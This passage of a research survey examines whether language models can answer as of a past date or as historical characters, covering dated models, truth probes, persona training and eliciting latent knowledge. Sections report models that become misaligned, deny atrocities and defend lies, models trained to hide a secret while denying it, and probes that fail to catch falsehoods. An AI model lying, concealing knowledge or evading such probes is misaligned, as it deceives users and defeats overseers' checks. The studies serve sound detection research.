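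Other prompts also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff in a short sentence and recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on the causal questions rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. A plain request to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. These rates can't be compared with those in the first study. With the original instruction and the same loose criterion, which counted a changed answer as a success, GPT-4o succeeded 14% of the time in the first study and 57% in the second, which used only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff. The gap suggests that the selection and format of the questions matter a great deal.

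Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. For example, with a cutoff of 1810, the correct answer about the Battle of Waterloo is no. The model answered correctly 72% of the time on average with the plain instruction and about 90% with the best prompts, so later knowledge still affected about one answer in ten, even when the question asked directly about a single event.

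Gao and colleagues suggest that models might keep to a cutoff better after fine-tuning on such instructions. Training OLMo2 with a year in its system prompt was a small test of this idea, and it improved the year the model stated. Nobody has yet reported whether such training would help with the Olympics.

### Models that never read the later text

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on text from before the cutoff. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of web pages crawled no later than its cutoff year. Pages are often crawled later than they were written, but this does no harm because a page can't contain news from after it was crawled.

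Turning these base models into chat models could have given them knowledge from after their time, because modern people or modern models write the usual training dialogues. Yan and colleagues therefore had a current model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the document and a fixed list of function words. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule. A modern model still helped choose the documents and decided what to ask about them, so the selection may still reflect slight hindsight.

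The researchers checked the cutoffs with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and found a clear reversal at each cutoff date. When asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025, the 2024 model had no information about it but invented a wrong answer instead of saying so. A model fine-tuned to play a speaker from before 2025 would have to recognise the name and then respond as if it were unfamiliar.

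Lacking recent text reduced the models' general ability only slightly. On a set of standard tests, the 2013 version averaged 39.4 and the 2024 version 41.8. Yan and colleagues also compared their 2024 model head-to-head with models from two other families built on the same principle, ChronoGPT and PIT. It won 81% of the time against ChronoGPT's model and slightly less than half the time against PIT's, which has three times as many parameters.

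Dated models also make it possible to measure what hindsight adds. The researchers had models classify 61,290 daily news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and compared the answers with the next day's returns. In one condition, a model whose cutoff was the previous year judged each year's headlines. In the other, the 2024 model judged them all. The 2024 model's signal predicted returns more strongly: a difference of one standard deviation in the signal corresponded to a difference in returns of 0.330 percentage points, against 0.283 for the earlier models. A better grasp of English could explain some of this, but the researchers think it unlikely, since every version had the same amount of training and older versions of PIT predicted about as well as newer ones. If they are right, later knowledge influenced the 2024 model's judgements even though the task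 didn't call for it, much as the pandemic influenced answers about the Olympics.

Yan and colleagues state that this freedom from hindsight can't be added to a model already trained on later text. For LoRA and QLoRA, this is true at least literally, because removing the added weights restores the original model. Whether later knowledge still affects answers while those weights are in place has to be tested. In Qwen it occasionally did, as the passage about the Earth's motion shows.

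Training from scratch is limited by the supply of text. The web provides 100 billion tokens for 2013, while De Bernardis's small model had about 30 million, most of them from books written long after Copernicus. For the distant past, the choice so far has been between a fluent model whose training data includes later discoveries and a model trained without them that can barely finish a paragraph.

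The DatedGPT series allows a direct comparison for recent years. One could fine-tune its 2024 model on dated questions until it answers as of 2013, then compare it with the real 2013 model, which has the same architecture and amount of training. Both should name the same officeholders. The informative differences would be in the tense they use for 2016, the Olympics they name as next, and how they rate a headline about a company that later failed.

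## Does a model trained to speak as a historical person represent that person's beliefs as true?

A model can name the officeholders of 2010 or write like a medieval astronomer while its network retains modern facts. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether this also holds when a chat model speaks as a historical person. Their Darwin character, for example, readily says that light travels through an aether, and they wanted to know whether the underlying model comes to represent that claim as true.

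The answer depended on how the model was trained. After fine-tuning on a few hundred replies in Darwin's voice, the model played a convincing Darwin, but its truth scores barely changed. A longer procedure for instilling a character changed them more. The largest change came from training on bad medical advice, which describes no character, and it affected quite different claims.

### The characters and their beliefs

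Ten of the fifteen characters are real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a radio engineer of the 1930s. History gives a fairly firm idea of what such characters should believe, which is much harder to say of someone like Voldemort. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote statements for each character in eight categories, including controls such as absurdly false statements. Four of the categories combine modern truth with the character's opinion:

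| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: an aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood.

The two chat models were Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. The lightest way to give them a character was a system prompt describing the person's period, manner and knowledge. Another way was to put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life into the conversation without naming the person.

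For persona fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same 300 questions in the role of each character, and the researchers trained the model on these answers with LoRA. One question was about a smell that reminds the character of a place, and the answer for Darwin was rotting leaves in the forests of Brazil. Such answers convey a voice and a biography but very little physics. A higher truth score for the aether would therefore have required generalization to a new subject, much like the generalization from bird names to telegraphs.

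The remaining methods were Open Character Training and, for comparison, fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment.

### Open Character Training step by step

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced this procedure to give assistants a lasting manner, such as sarcasm or warmth. The procedure begins with a constitution, a list of about ten handwritten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous assistant includes a statement that the assistant is not afraid to tease gently.

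The next stage is distillation. A teacher model receives the constitution and answers a collection of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts as its ordinary self. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to prefer the teacher's answer $y^+$ to its own answer $y^-$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

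Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_0$ gives the model's probabilities before training, $\pi$ gives its current probabilities, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is set to 0.1. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. If the in-character answer becomes 20 times more likely and the ordinary answer 20 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.44. Unlike persona fine-tuning, which only rewards the character's replies, DPO also pushes the model away from the default assistant's replies.

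In the last stage, introspection, the distilled model generates its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Training ends with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts.

Introspection makes the character more persistent. Maiya and colleagues had an untrained model answer a prompt, then asked the trained model to say more. A classifier identified the character of Llama 3.1 8B with an F1 score of 0.79 after distillation alone and 0.95 after the full procedure, which adds introspection. Their eleven characters were all styles of assistant, and they describe the training as changing manner more than content, so it was an open question whether it could also change beliefs about physics.

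### Results on both models

The table gives the results for Llama. Truth scores are calibrated so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. "Claims defended" is the share of false claims that the model maintained when challenged. The last column is the share of later answers consistent with the false claim.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Claims defended | Consistent later answers |
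|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

These rises are not strictly comparable. The +0.124 is the rise in era-believed statements relative to era-false ones at layer 30, and the same measure is +0.201 at layer 56. The +0.28 is also from layer 56, but it is the rise in falsehoods about historical atrocities, not measured relative to other statements.

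In Qwen 3 8B, era-believed statements gained 0.047 relative to era-false ones after persona fine-tuning and 0.089 after Open Character Training. In the misaligned model, atrocity falsehoods rose by about 0.15. The model defended 17.3% of claims after persona fine-tuning and 42% after Open Character Training, and the misaligned model defended 43%. After persona fine-tuning, 26.4% of the model's later answers were consistent with the claim, compared with 66% and 79% in two misaligned versions with different amounts of training.

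Llama stayed in character after persona fine-tuning, so poor role-play does not explain the small changes. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 98.4% of replies to be in character and rated their agreement with the character's worldview at 86.8 out of 100. With a system prompt alone, the figures were 100% and 59.0. Biographical facts elicited the character less reliably. Even with 32 facts, Llama took on the character in only about half of its replies, with rates of 80 to 100% for more famous people and zero for some obscure ones.

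The persona models usually backed down when challenged. For example, the Darwin model first said that the aether pervades all space, then said that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The models defended 64.9% of the truths that the character would accept, but only 14.2% of the falsehoods that people of the character's era believed and 0.5% of the falsehoods that they rejected.

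After Open Character Training, Llama defended 62% of falsehoods that people of the era believed, up 48 percentage points, and 13.5% of falsehoods that they would have rejected, up 13 points. Some of the increase is probably stubbornness, since the procedure makes characters persistent. But stubbornness should apply to both kinds of falsehood, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

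Open Character Training was also the only persona method that made Llama doubt what the character would have doubted. Truth scores fell by 0.146 more for statements disbelieved in the character's era than for statements accepted as true then, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A model with Darwin's worldview should both accept the aether and deny that continents drift.

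### Accepted falsehoods stayed on the false side

With all four persona methods, falsehoods that the character would accept (era-believed statements) scored higher on the probe than era-false statements. At layer 56 of Llama, the difference in raw probe score was 0.46 with biographical facts, 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.93 with persona fine-tuning and 0.56 with Open Character Training. The difference was positive for at least 14 of the 15 characters with each method.

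Most of the difference came from a fall in the scores of era-false statements. At layer 30, persona fine-tuning lowered these scores by 1.67, those of era-true statements by 1.00, and those of era-believed statements by 0.07. Era-believed claims such as the aether therefore came closer to the truths Darwin accepted only because the scores of those truths dropped. The layer-30 figures call for caution because the probe fails there on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe ranks true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.92, era-believed claims still scored close to era-false ones.

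Sturgeon and colleagues think models are just very good at pretending to be wrong. This raises the question of how a model selects which errors to make when its truth scores are nearly the same for false claims Darwin believed and false claims he would have rejected.

### A separate direction for what the character would believe

A possible answer comes from the separate classifier that distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy, although its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. Before any persona training, the truth probe gave average raw scores of −1.10 to era-believed statements, −0.97 to era-false statements and +0.41 to era-true statements.

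Suppose the activations had only two coordinates, $t$ for whether a statement is true and $e$ for whether Darwin would accept it:

| Statement | $t$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Species evolve by natural selection | +1 | +1 |
| An aether transmits light | −1 | +1 |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | −1 | −1 |
| The continents drift | +1 | −1 |

A truth probe cannot distinguish the aether from the orbiting Sun because it uses only $t$, but the new classifier separates them perfectly using only $e$. To play Darwin, the network would have to select its statements by $e$ instead of $t$, and neither coordinate of any statement would need to change. This would explain how a model can play a role so well while its truth scores hardly move. It also resembles how Joshi and colleagues' small networks apparently selected between a true and a false answer.

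It is less clear whether the new direction represents who would believe a statement. The instructions specified superseded theories for the era-believed statements, and fabrications and already debunked misconceptions for the era-false ones. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting famous old theories, regardless of who is speaking. One could test this by presenting the aether statement with Darwin as the character and then with Thucydides, who lived more than two thousand years before the theory. The score should be high only for Darwin if the direction represents the character's opinion, but high for both if it marks well-known errors of the past.

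### The misaligned models faced other questions

Sturgeon and colleagues tested the misaligned models on thirteen sets of 200 pairs, each with a true statement and a false or malicious counterpart. They did not ask these models about the aether. The +0.28 is the average for the two sets with the largest rises on Llama, one denying historical atrocities and the other praising the people responsible. Averaged over all thirteen sets, the rise is about 0.11 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen 3 8B. Many of the statements are moral judgements, such as the claim that torture is a legitimate method, whereas the probe was trained on plain factual statements.

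Scores for the two atrocity sets rose the most in all three model families tested, although the training data were about medicine. On Llama, scores for simple factual controls rose by only 0.01. Training on insecure code instead of medical advice also raised the scores for atrocity denial in a third chat model, Qwen 2.5 14B, but lowered those for statements in favour of AI dominance by 0.36, so any new worldview would be uneven across topics.

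The researchers also tested whether the misaligned models behaved differently only because they had received more training. They trained models on replies in the voice of Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for the misaligned models. With 7,049 examples, Llama's truth scores rose by 0.17 for claims believed in her era, compared with 0.44 for atrocity claims in the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model. The amount of training therefore does not explain the difference in behaviour, and training on many more in-character replies did not produce the firmness seen with Open Character Training.

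The size of the probe effect is less certain. On Qwen 3 8B with 4,000 examples, the rise was slightly larger for the character than for the misaligned model, and both were close to zero. Also, even when the amount of training is matched, the two kinds of model are tested on different kinds of statement. A direct test would use both kinds of statement on both kinds of model.

### Rotated truth directions

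At layer 56, persona fine-tuning rotated Llama's truth direction least (cosine 0.82), emergent misalignment rotated it more (0.58), and Open Character Training rotated it most (0.40). Open Character Training had only an intermediate effect on truth scores, so rotation is a poor measure of how far a worldview has changed. Sturgeon and colleagues compare the 0.58 for emergent misalignment with a cosine of 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, but the 0.97 comes from layer 30. They suggest that the contrast fits their view that emergent misalignment changes a worldview, whereas persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains.

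The scores are harder to interpret because the researchers used a new probe for each misaligned model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. In a game where Llama 3.1 8B had to deceive a rival, probes refitted for each of 14 system prompts had AUCs from 0.08 to 1.00 on the true answer, although the model's weights never changed. A single fixed probe had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.00.

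Sturgeon's misalignment result passes this check. With the original probe and scale, atrocity denial rose by 0.48 instead of 0.29 on Llama, and by 0.52 instead of 0.16 on Qwen 3 8B. But a fixed scale also picks up general shifts, and in the most heavily trained models such a shift raised the scores of harmless controls too.

The evidence on Open Character Training is weaker, because the gain of era-believed over era-false statements on Llama varies about tenfold with the probe and scale used. To rule out an effect of topic alone, the researchers removed from the activations the direction that separates these two kinds of falsehood. This left 61% of the gain on Llama and 78% on Qwen, so some of it probably lies along a truth direction. The original probe did not show the fall in era-disbelieved truths on Llama, so the evidence for it comes from the retrained probe and the model's denials.

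*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. In its experiment, a vector taken from the original Llama 3.3 70B raised the misaligned model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%. Both findings can be right. Honesty concerns whether a model says what it represents as true, and may have its own direction. A vector can also work well after the direction has rotated considerably, since at a cosine of 0.58 more than half of the vector's length still lies along the new direction.

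### The persona prompt and who makes the statement

Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's system prompt in place when they scored the persona-tuned models. The lead of era-believed over era-false statements at layer 56 was 0.86 with the prompt alone and 0.93 with fine-tuning as well, a difference within sampling error. On this measure, training on 300 replies added almost nothing to a good description of the character. In a separate check of the probes, they left the prompt out and found the truth direction just as stable, but the effects differed in size. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning requires measuring the lead in models that get no description of the character.

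Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out that the statements came in the user's turn, so the model was reading a claim about the aether rather than making one. They collected 8,916 answers that three chat models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave in their own words. The models gave half of these answers as the ordinary assistant and half while playing characters such as a Ptolemaic astronomer, a phlogiston chemist and a flat-earther.

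Many of the eight existing probes tested failed to detect the characters' falsehoods, especially when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt. All eight also failed at least one of three tests of whether a probe confuses truth with something else, such as how likely an answer is or whether it follows instructions. A new probe, trained partly on correct answers that break an instruction, separated truth from falsehood best. This supports the main conclusion for prompted characters, because the probe could still read the assistant's own view of the facts while the model said something else. The older probes' failures are a reason to be cautious about any single probe, including the one used for Darwin.

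Other results suggest that role-play can have a larger effect on what the network represents as factual. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fed the chat model Gemma 3 27B existing conversations in which an assistant gradually takes on a strange role. In one, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By then, the network represented false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its representations of ordinary science questions had hardly changed. The researchers applied their probe to the assistant's yes-or-no answers, which may partly explain why they found much larger changes than the experiments that used statements from a user.

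When the same model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, these representations switched depending on which side it was arguing. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to the role the model was playing, not to a change in its knowledge or beliefs. A few turns of conversation can reverse truth scores without any training, so it is hard to infer a new worldview from a rise in those scores after fine-tuning.

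### Plausible sentences and persistent liars

The model tended to defend claims with higher truth scores more firmly when challenged (a correlation of 0.21), which is some evidence that the probe measures more than plausibility. But plausible claims might get both a high score and a firm defence, so Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each score. The correlation fell to 0.15.

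The misaligned model, by contrast, showed no such relation within categories. It reasoned from about 82% of false claims regardless of how much their scores had moved, so its behaviour gives little support to the idea that the particular claims whose scores rose have become beliefs.

The misaligned models also defended their falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% versus 35% on Llama, and 43% versus 21% on Qwen 3 8B). The original models did the reverse. This rules out a general refusal to back down, but a speaker with mistaken beliefs about history should still defend ordinary truths, such as that Paris is in France. The misaligned models also frequently defended harmless falsehoods, from a set that includes the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, as one might expect from a character who lies and sticks to the lie.

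Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, provide some support for the idea that such a model is lying. They fine-tuned copies of the chat model Qwen3.6-27B, each to assert one false claim, and every copy did. The more strongly a copy still represented the true fact, the more misaligned its answers to unrelated questions tended to be, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. They propose that the conflict between assertion and belief causes the misalignment. However, they tested facts in the training data, whereas Sturgeon tested claims about history after training on medicine. A model might still represent the correct medical advice while its representation of history changes. Applying the truth probe to the medical claims would test this.

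According to the LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play, so a model's denial of an atrocity would be better evidence of belief than its claim that the aether exists. But this test relies on the model's refusals, which fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment tends to weaken.

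### What this means for eliciting a world model

A researcher who wants the answers someone would have given in 1882 doesn't necessarily need a model that represents them as true. If the model represents what Darwin would accept separately from what is true, good training could teach it to reason from Darwin's beliefs without changing its truth scores. The training would then succeed if the model's later answers followed from those beliefs. Later answers did so about a third of the time after persona fine-tuning and 70% of the time after Open Character Training.

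Emergent misalignment did better on this measure, with 82%, but it is a poor example of how to elicit a worldview. Its falsehoods, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, do not belong to any period or school of thought, even when the model reasons from them. The result still shows that fine-tuning can shift truth scores on subjects absent from the training data. Open Character Training on Llama is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can shift these scores toward a coherent historical picture, at least a little.

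The result for persona fine-tuning may be weak partly because the training questions covered topics such as smells and personal change, which have little to do with physics. Training on three hundred answers about light, disease and the age of the Earth would be a fairer test, provided that the researchers excluded any mention of the aether.

All the models had also learned to answer as a modern assistant before the persona fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues replicated their results across model sizes and families, but only in chat models. On the mixture view, a base model has no default speaker to overcome, so training on the same 300 replies might change it more. A base model might equally have no single view of the facts for a truth probe to find. Running persona fine-tuning on the base version of Qwen 3 8B, without a system prompt, would help show how much of the Darwin persona's reluctance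 to defend the aether comes from assistant training.

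## Can a fine-tuned character know less than the model that produces it?

Fine-tuning can make a chat model write like Darwin while its network still represents Darwin's errors as false. The modern facts it retains may influence what the character says. If they do, the character will sometimes give answers that no Victorian could have given, even if its style fits the period.

The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) describes two hypotheses about how a chat model relates to its character. On the predictor hypothesis, the model has its own picture of the world and a separate picture of what its character believes, and it outputs what it expects the character to say, including the character's mistakes. On the just-persona hypothesis, no separate predictor exists. The model pursues the character's values with everything it knows, so the character can't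 be ignorant of anything the model knows. The researchers would prefer the second to be true, because a separate predictor could have values of its own that are hard to detect.

### Simulators, authors and assistants

An older account attributes the limits to the character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is a base model together with the procedure that draws text from it, from the simulacra, which are the characters it generates. The simulator has at least the combined capacities of all its characters, but it has no beliefs, goals or true voice of its own. Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down". As on the mixture view, each new line of a conversation narrows the range of characters that fit it.

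Shanahan and colleagues' main example of a false belief comes from a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it names France, the 2018 winners. They interpret this as the model playing an honest, well-informed person speaking from the standpoint of 2018. But this character knows no less than its model, since the weights don't contain Argentina's victory either. The harder case is a model trained on text about the 2022 result that plays someone from 2018. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models, and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after further training, which is roughly what has happened if the just-persona hypothesis is right.

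*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this account to chat models. Pretraining teaches a model many personas, and assistant training refines one of them, the Assistant. The formal statement in *the persona selection model*, a forum copy of the essay, treats each training answer as evidence about what the Assistant is like. To predict a reply, one asks what the trained model believes the Assistant would do. The model's beliefs about the Assistant can differ from its beliefs about the world. Similarly, an author who knows that water boils at 100°C can write a character who says it boils at 50°C.

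Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to its characters. On the shoggoth view, the model has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character answers. If developers trained a model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a well-informed character who lies about the Games, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would not be lying, and would know less than the model. Asking about other events of 2022 or 2023 in the same conversation might show which character is answering, because only the well-informed one would know about them.

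Some observations by Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is a predictor. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Another experiment suggests that the model is not purely a predictor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to complete a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task it prefers and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, Sonnet 4.5's base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected what the model wrote as the user.

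The two hypotheses predict the same reply to most questions. Assistant training rewards accurate answers on nearly every subject, and the character that best fits those answers knows whatever the model knows. To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter needs a fact that the model knows but expects its character to get wrong.

### Documents about Qwen3's mistakes

The researchers created such facts for the chat model Qwen3-32B. For example, the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses zinc, and they generated documents in which Qwen3 is known for believing that the enzyme uses magnesium. All the documents were of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". They generated about 20,000 documents for each belief, averaging 1,000 tokens, and mixed them with twice as many ordinary web pages. They trained the model using synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a claim through documents that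 presuppose it. The training data included no examples of Qwen3 actually making the mistake.

They then asked 16 questions, four times each. Half were about Qwen3's reputation (does Qwen get anything wrong about enzymes?) and half were about the fact itself (zinc or magnesium?). A judge model rated how strongly each reply expressed the belief in question, on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers repeated the test under five conditions: a short system prompt stating that the model is Qwen3, a long one like those in commercial products, one stating that it is Claude, one asking it to play Qwen3 as well as it can, and no system prompt. A predictor should answer magnesium as Qwen3 and zinc as Claude. If the model is just its persona and the persona values honesty, it should answer zinc every time.

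With all five prompts, the trained model said that Qwen makes the mistake. It made the mistake itself more often when the prompt mentioned Qwen, and most often when asked to play Qwen. In one experiment, the documents described Qwen as believing that the enzyme complex pyruvate dehydrogenase does not need lipoic acid. With the short Qwen prompt, one reply agreed and supported the claim with a fictitious chemical mechanism. With the Claude prompt, a reply to the same question explained correctly why lipoic acid is essential. (The researchers chose these replies as extreme examples.)

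The pattern held for three of the five harmless beliefs in the post. A false belief about haemoglobin hardly affected the answers, and the model repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as readily under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen prompts. That misconception was already famous, so the model didn't need the new documents to associate it with a speaker.

Harmful beliefs had much less effect. One of the four was the false belief that nickel carbonyl, a very poisonous compound, forms only under industrial conditions, when it forms at room temperature. The researchers suggest that the model may be like an actor who has values of its own and won't deliver every line, though they allow that the harmful claims may have been less plausible. A reader of the post proposed instead that the model does predict its character, but assistant training has added a filter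 that suppresses false or dangerous statements. The reader recommended testing traits such as favourite colours, which no developer has reason to suppress. The researchers came close to this in another experiment, where they trained a model on documents claiming that Qwen uses the name "Thorne" unusually often, and the model did so when prompted as Qwen.

Under the Qwen prompts, the model adopted the false belief within 500 training steps when it answered directly, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score when it reasoned first. Perhaps a longer reply gives the model more chances to recall the correct fact. If so, reasoning would affect historical characters too. A model that reasons at length before answering as Darwin may recall more of modern biology.

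The researchers also placed the documents in the conversation instead of training on them, though only about thirty documents (30,000 tokens) fitted. Under every system prompt, the model again said that Qwen makes the mistake but didn't make it itself. A predictor should have been able to use this information, but an honest person who reads that they are wrong about an enzyme would normally correct the error, and the just-persona hypothesis predicts that the model will do the same. The setup was artificial, though, because a user sent many documents about the model's defects and then asked about one of them.

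### A character who has read next year's news

In another experiment, the researchers taught Qwen3-32B eleven real events, nearly all from 2025, such as Mark Carney's victory in the Canadian election. They also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the model predicts what a character with that cutoff would say, it should decline to answer questions about these events, even though it has learned the answers.

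| System prompt | Refusals after training |
|---|---|
| Asked to play Qwen3 | 17% |
| Long Qwen3 prompt | 6% |
| Short Qwen3 prompt | 5% |
| Claude prompt | 2% |
| None | 0% |

Before training, when the model hadn't learned the events, it refused between 36% and 56% of the time, depending on the prompt. Refusals thus depended far more on what the model knew than on what its character could have known. The long prompt gave a different cutoff, January 2025, but ten of the eleven events came after that date too. The researchers say that if the model is predicting a character, the character appears to know everything the model knows.

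The predictor hypothesis could still be true despite this result if the model is a poor predictor. To refuse correctly, the model has to recall when the event happened and compare that date with the cutoff. Models apparently failed to combine two such steps when choosing verb tenses for dated events, even when they were not playing a character. The judge also counted refusals that gave no reason, so dates may not fully explain the small difference between 5% and 2%.

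### Prediction or obedience

The researchers call their findings a negative result overall. They had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3.

Even the positive part has another possible explanation. Developers train chat models to adopt the identity in the system prompt, so "You are Qwen3" may instruct the model to behave the way people say Qwen3 behaves. The researchers consider this explanation very plausible. They propose training the model to regard itself as a given persona, then testing it without a system prompt.

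The results without a system prompt somewhat support the instruction reading. Qwen3-32B presumably answers as Qwen3 by default, so a predictor should have made Qwen3's mistakes in that condition too. But the model made them less often than under the Qwen prompts, and it never refused questions about 2025. Alternatively, the model may not connect its default character with the Qwen3 in the documents. A simple check would be to ask it for its name without a system prompt.

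A simpler process could also explain part of the effect. The documents repeatedly put the name Qwen near a false statement about lipoic acid, so the model may have learned only to produce that statement when the name is present. Questions several steps removed from the claim, such as what a lipoic acid deficiency would do to a cell, could test for this.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Facts that a character ignores may still be readable from the network's activations. Alignment researchers have studied this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. Suppose a model has information that the people checking its answers lack, and its training rewards answers that sound convincing. Its output is then unreliable, but its activations may still contain the truth. Researchers would like to train a probe to extract it.

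People can label training examples for the probe only when they know the answers, and on those examples the model usually gives the true answer. A probe that detects whether a statement is true therefore fits the data as well as one that detects whether the model will say it. The two probes disagree only when the model's output is false.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for which the correct interpretation is known. They fine-tuned eight models, six of them from the Pythia series of base models, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 27 + 45 = 82, and places a city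 in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

The researchers trained probes on questions addressed to Alice and tested them on questions addressed to Bob. They measured each probe's AUC on a scale between two reference probes. The lower one was trained to predict Bob's answers and the upper one to predict the truth in Alice's contexts:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

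The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best AUC was 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between the reference values of 0.53 and 0.87. A separate detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from hers with an AUC of up to 0.95.

For sums this is perhaps unsurprising, because the network has to compute the correct total before it can raise the first digit. The hemisphere questions are better evidence that the network kept representing an answer it didn't use. Bob's rule needs only the longitude, but the best probe still recovered 92% of the gap.

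The probes were most reliable in the middle layers. In later layers, some followed the model's output instead of the truth. Plausibly, the network works out the facts first and then adapts them to the speaker.

The method had clear failures. On questions about authors, the two reference probes scored the same because the models had hardly learned Bob's error, so the share recovered means little. On science questions, the best probe recovered only 40%. Probes designed to work without labels did worse when the researchers gave them all the data, including Bob's questions, and one method fell from 54% to 15%.

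Mallen and colleagues trained their models on Alice's correct answers and Bob's errors together, which rewarded the network for retaining knowledge of the correct answers. The training data for Darwin, a historical character, had no counterpart to Alice. Truth scores still changed little after training on Darwin's replies, which suggests that the knowledge survives anyway, at least when training is light.

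### Models that hide what they know

Later researchers have studied characters who conceal a fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), several of the same researchers trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender.

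The most effective techniques in that study started the model's reply with a fixed phrase and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret. These characters are well-informed liars, like the one in the Olympics example, because the knowledge shapes their replies all along. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the main one leaves out.

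### Denied knowledge that still affects answers

A character's denial is therefore poor evidence that the character lacks the knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how such knowledge affects answers to questions that have no correct answer. They asked models from OpenAI and Google to play survey respondents who, according to the prompt, had never heard of a particular product, substance or organisation. The respondents rated it from 1 to 7, and also rated an invented item with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a food supplement.

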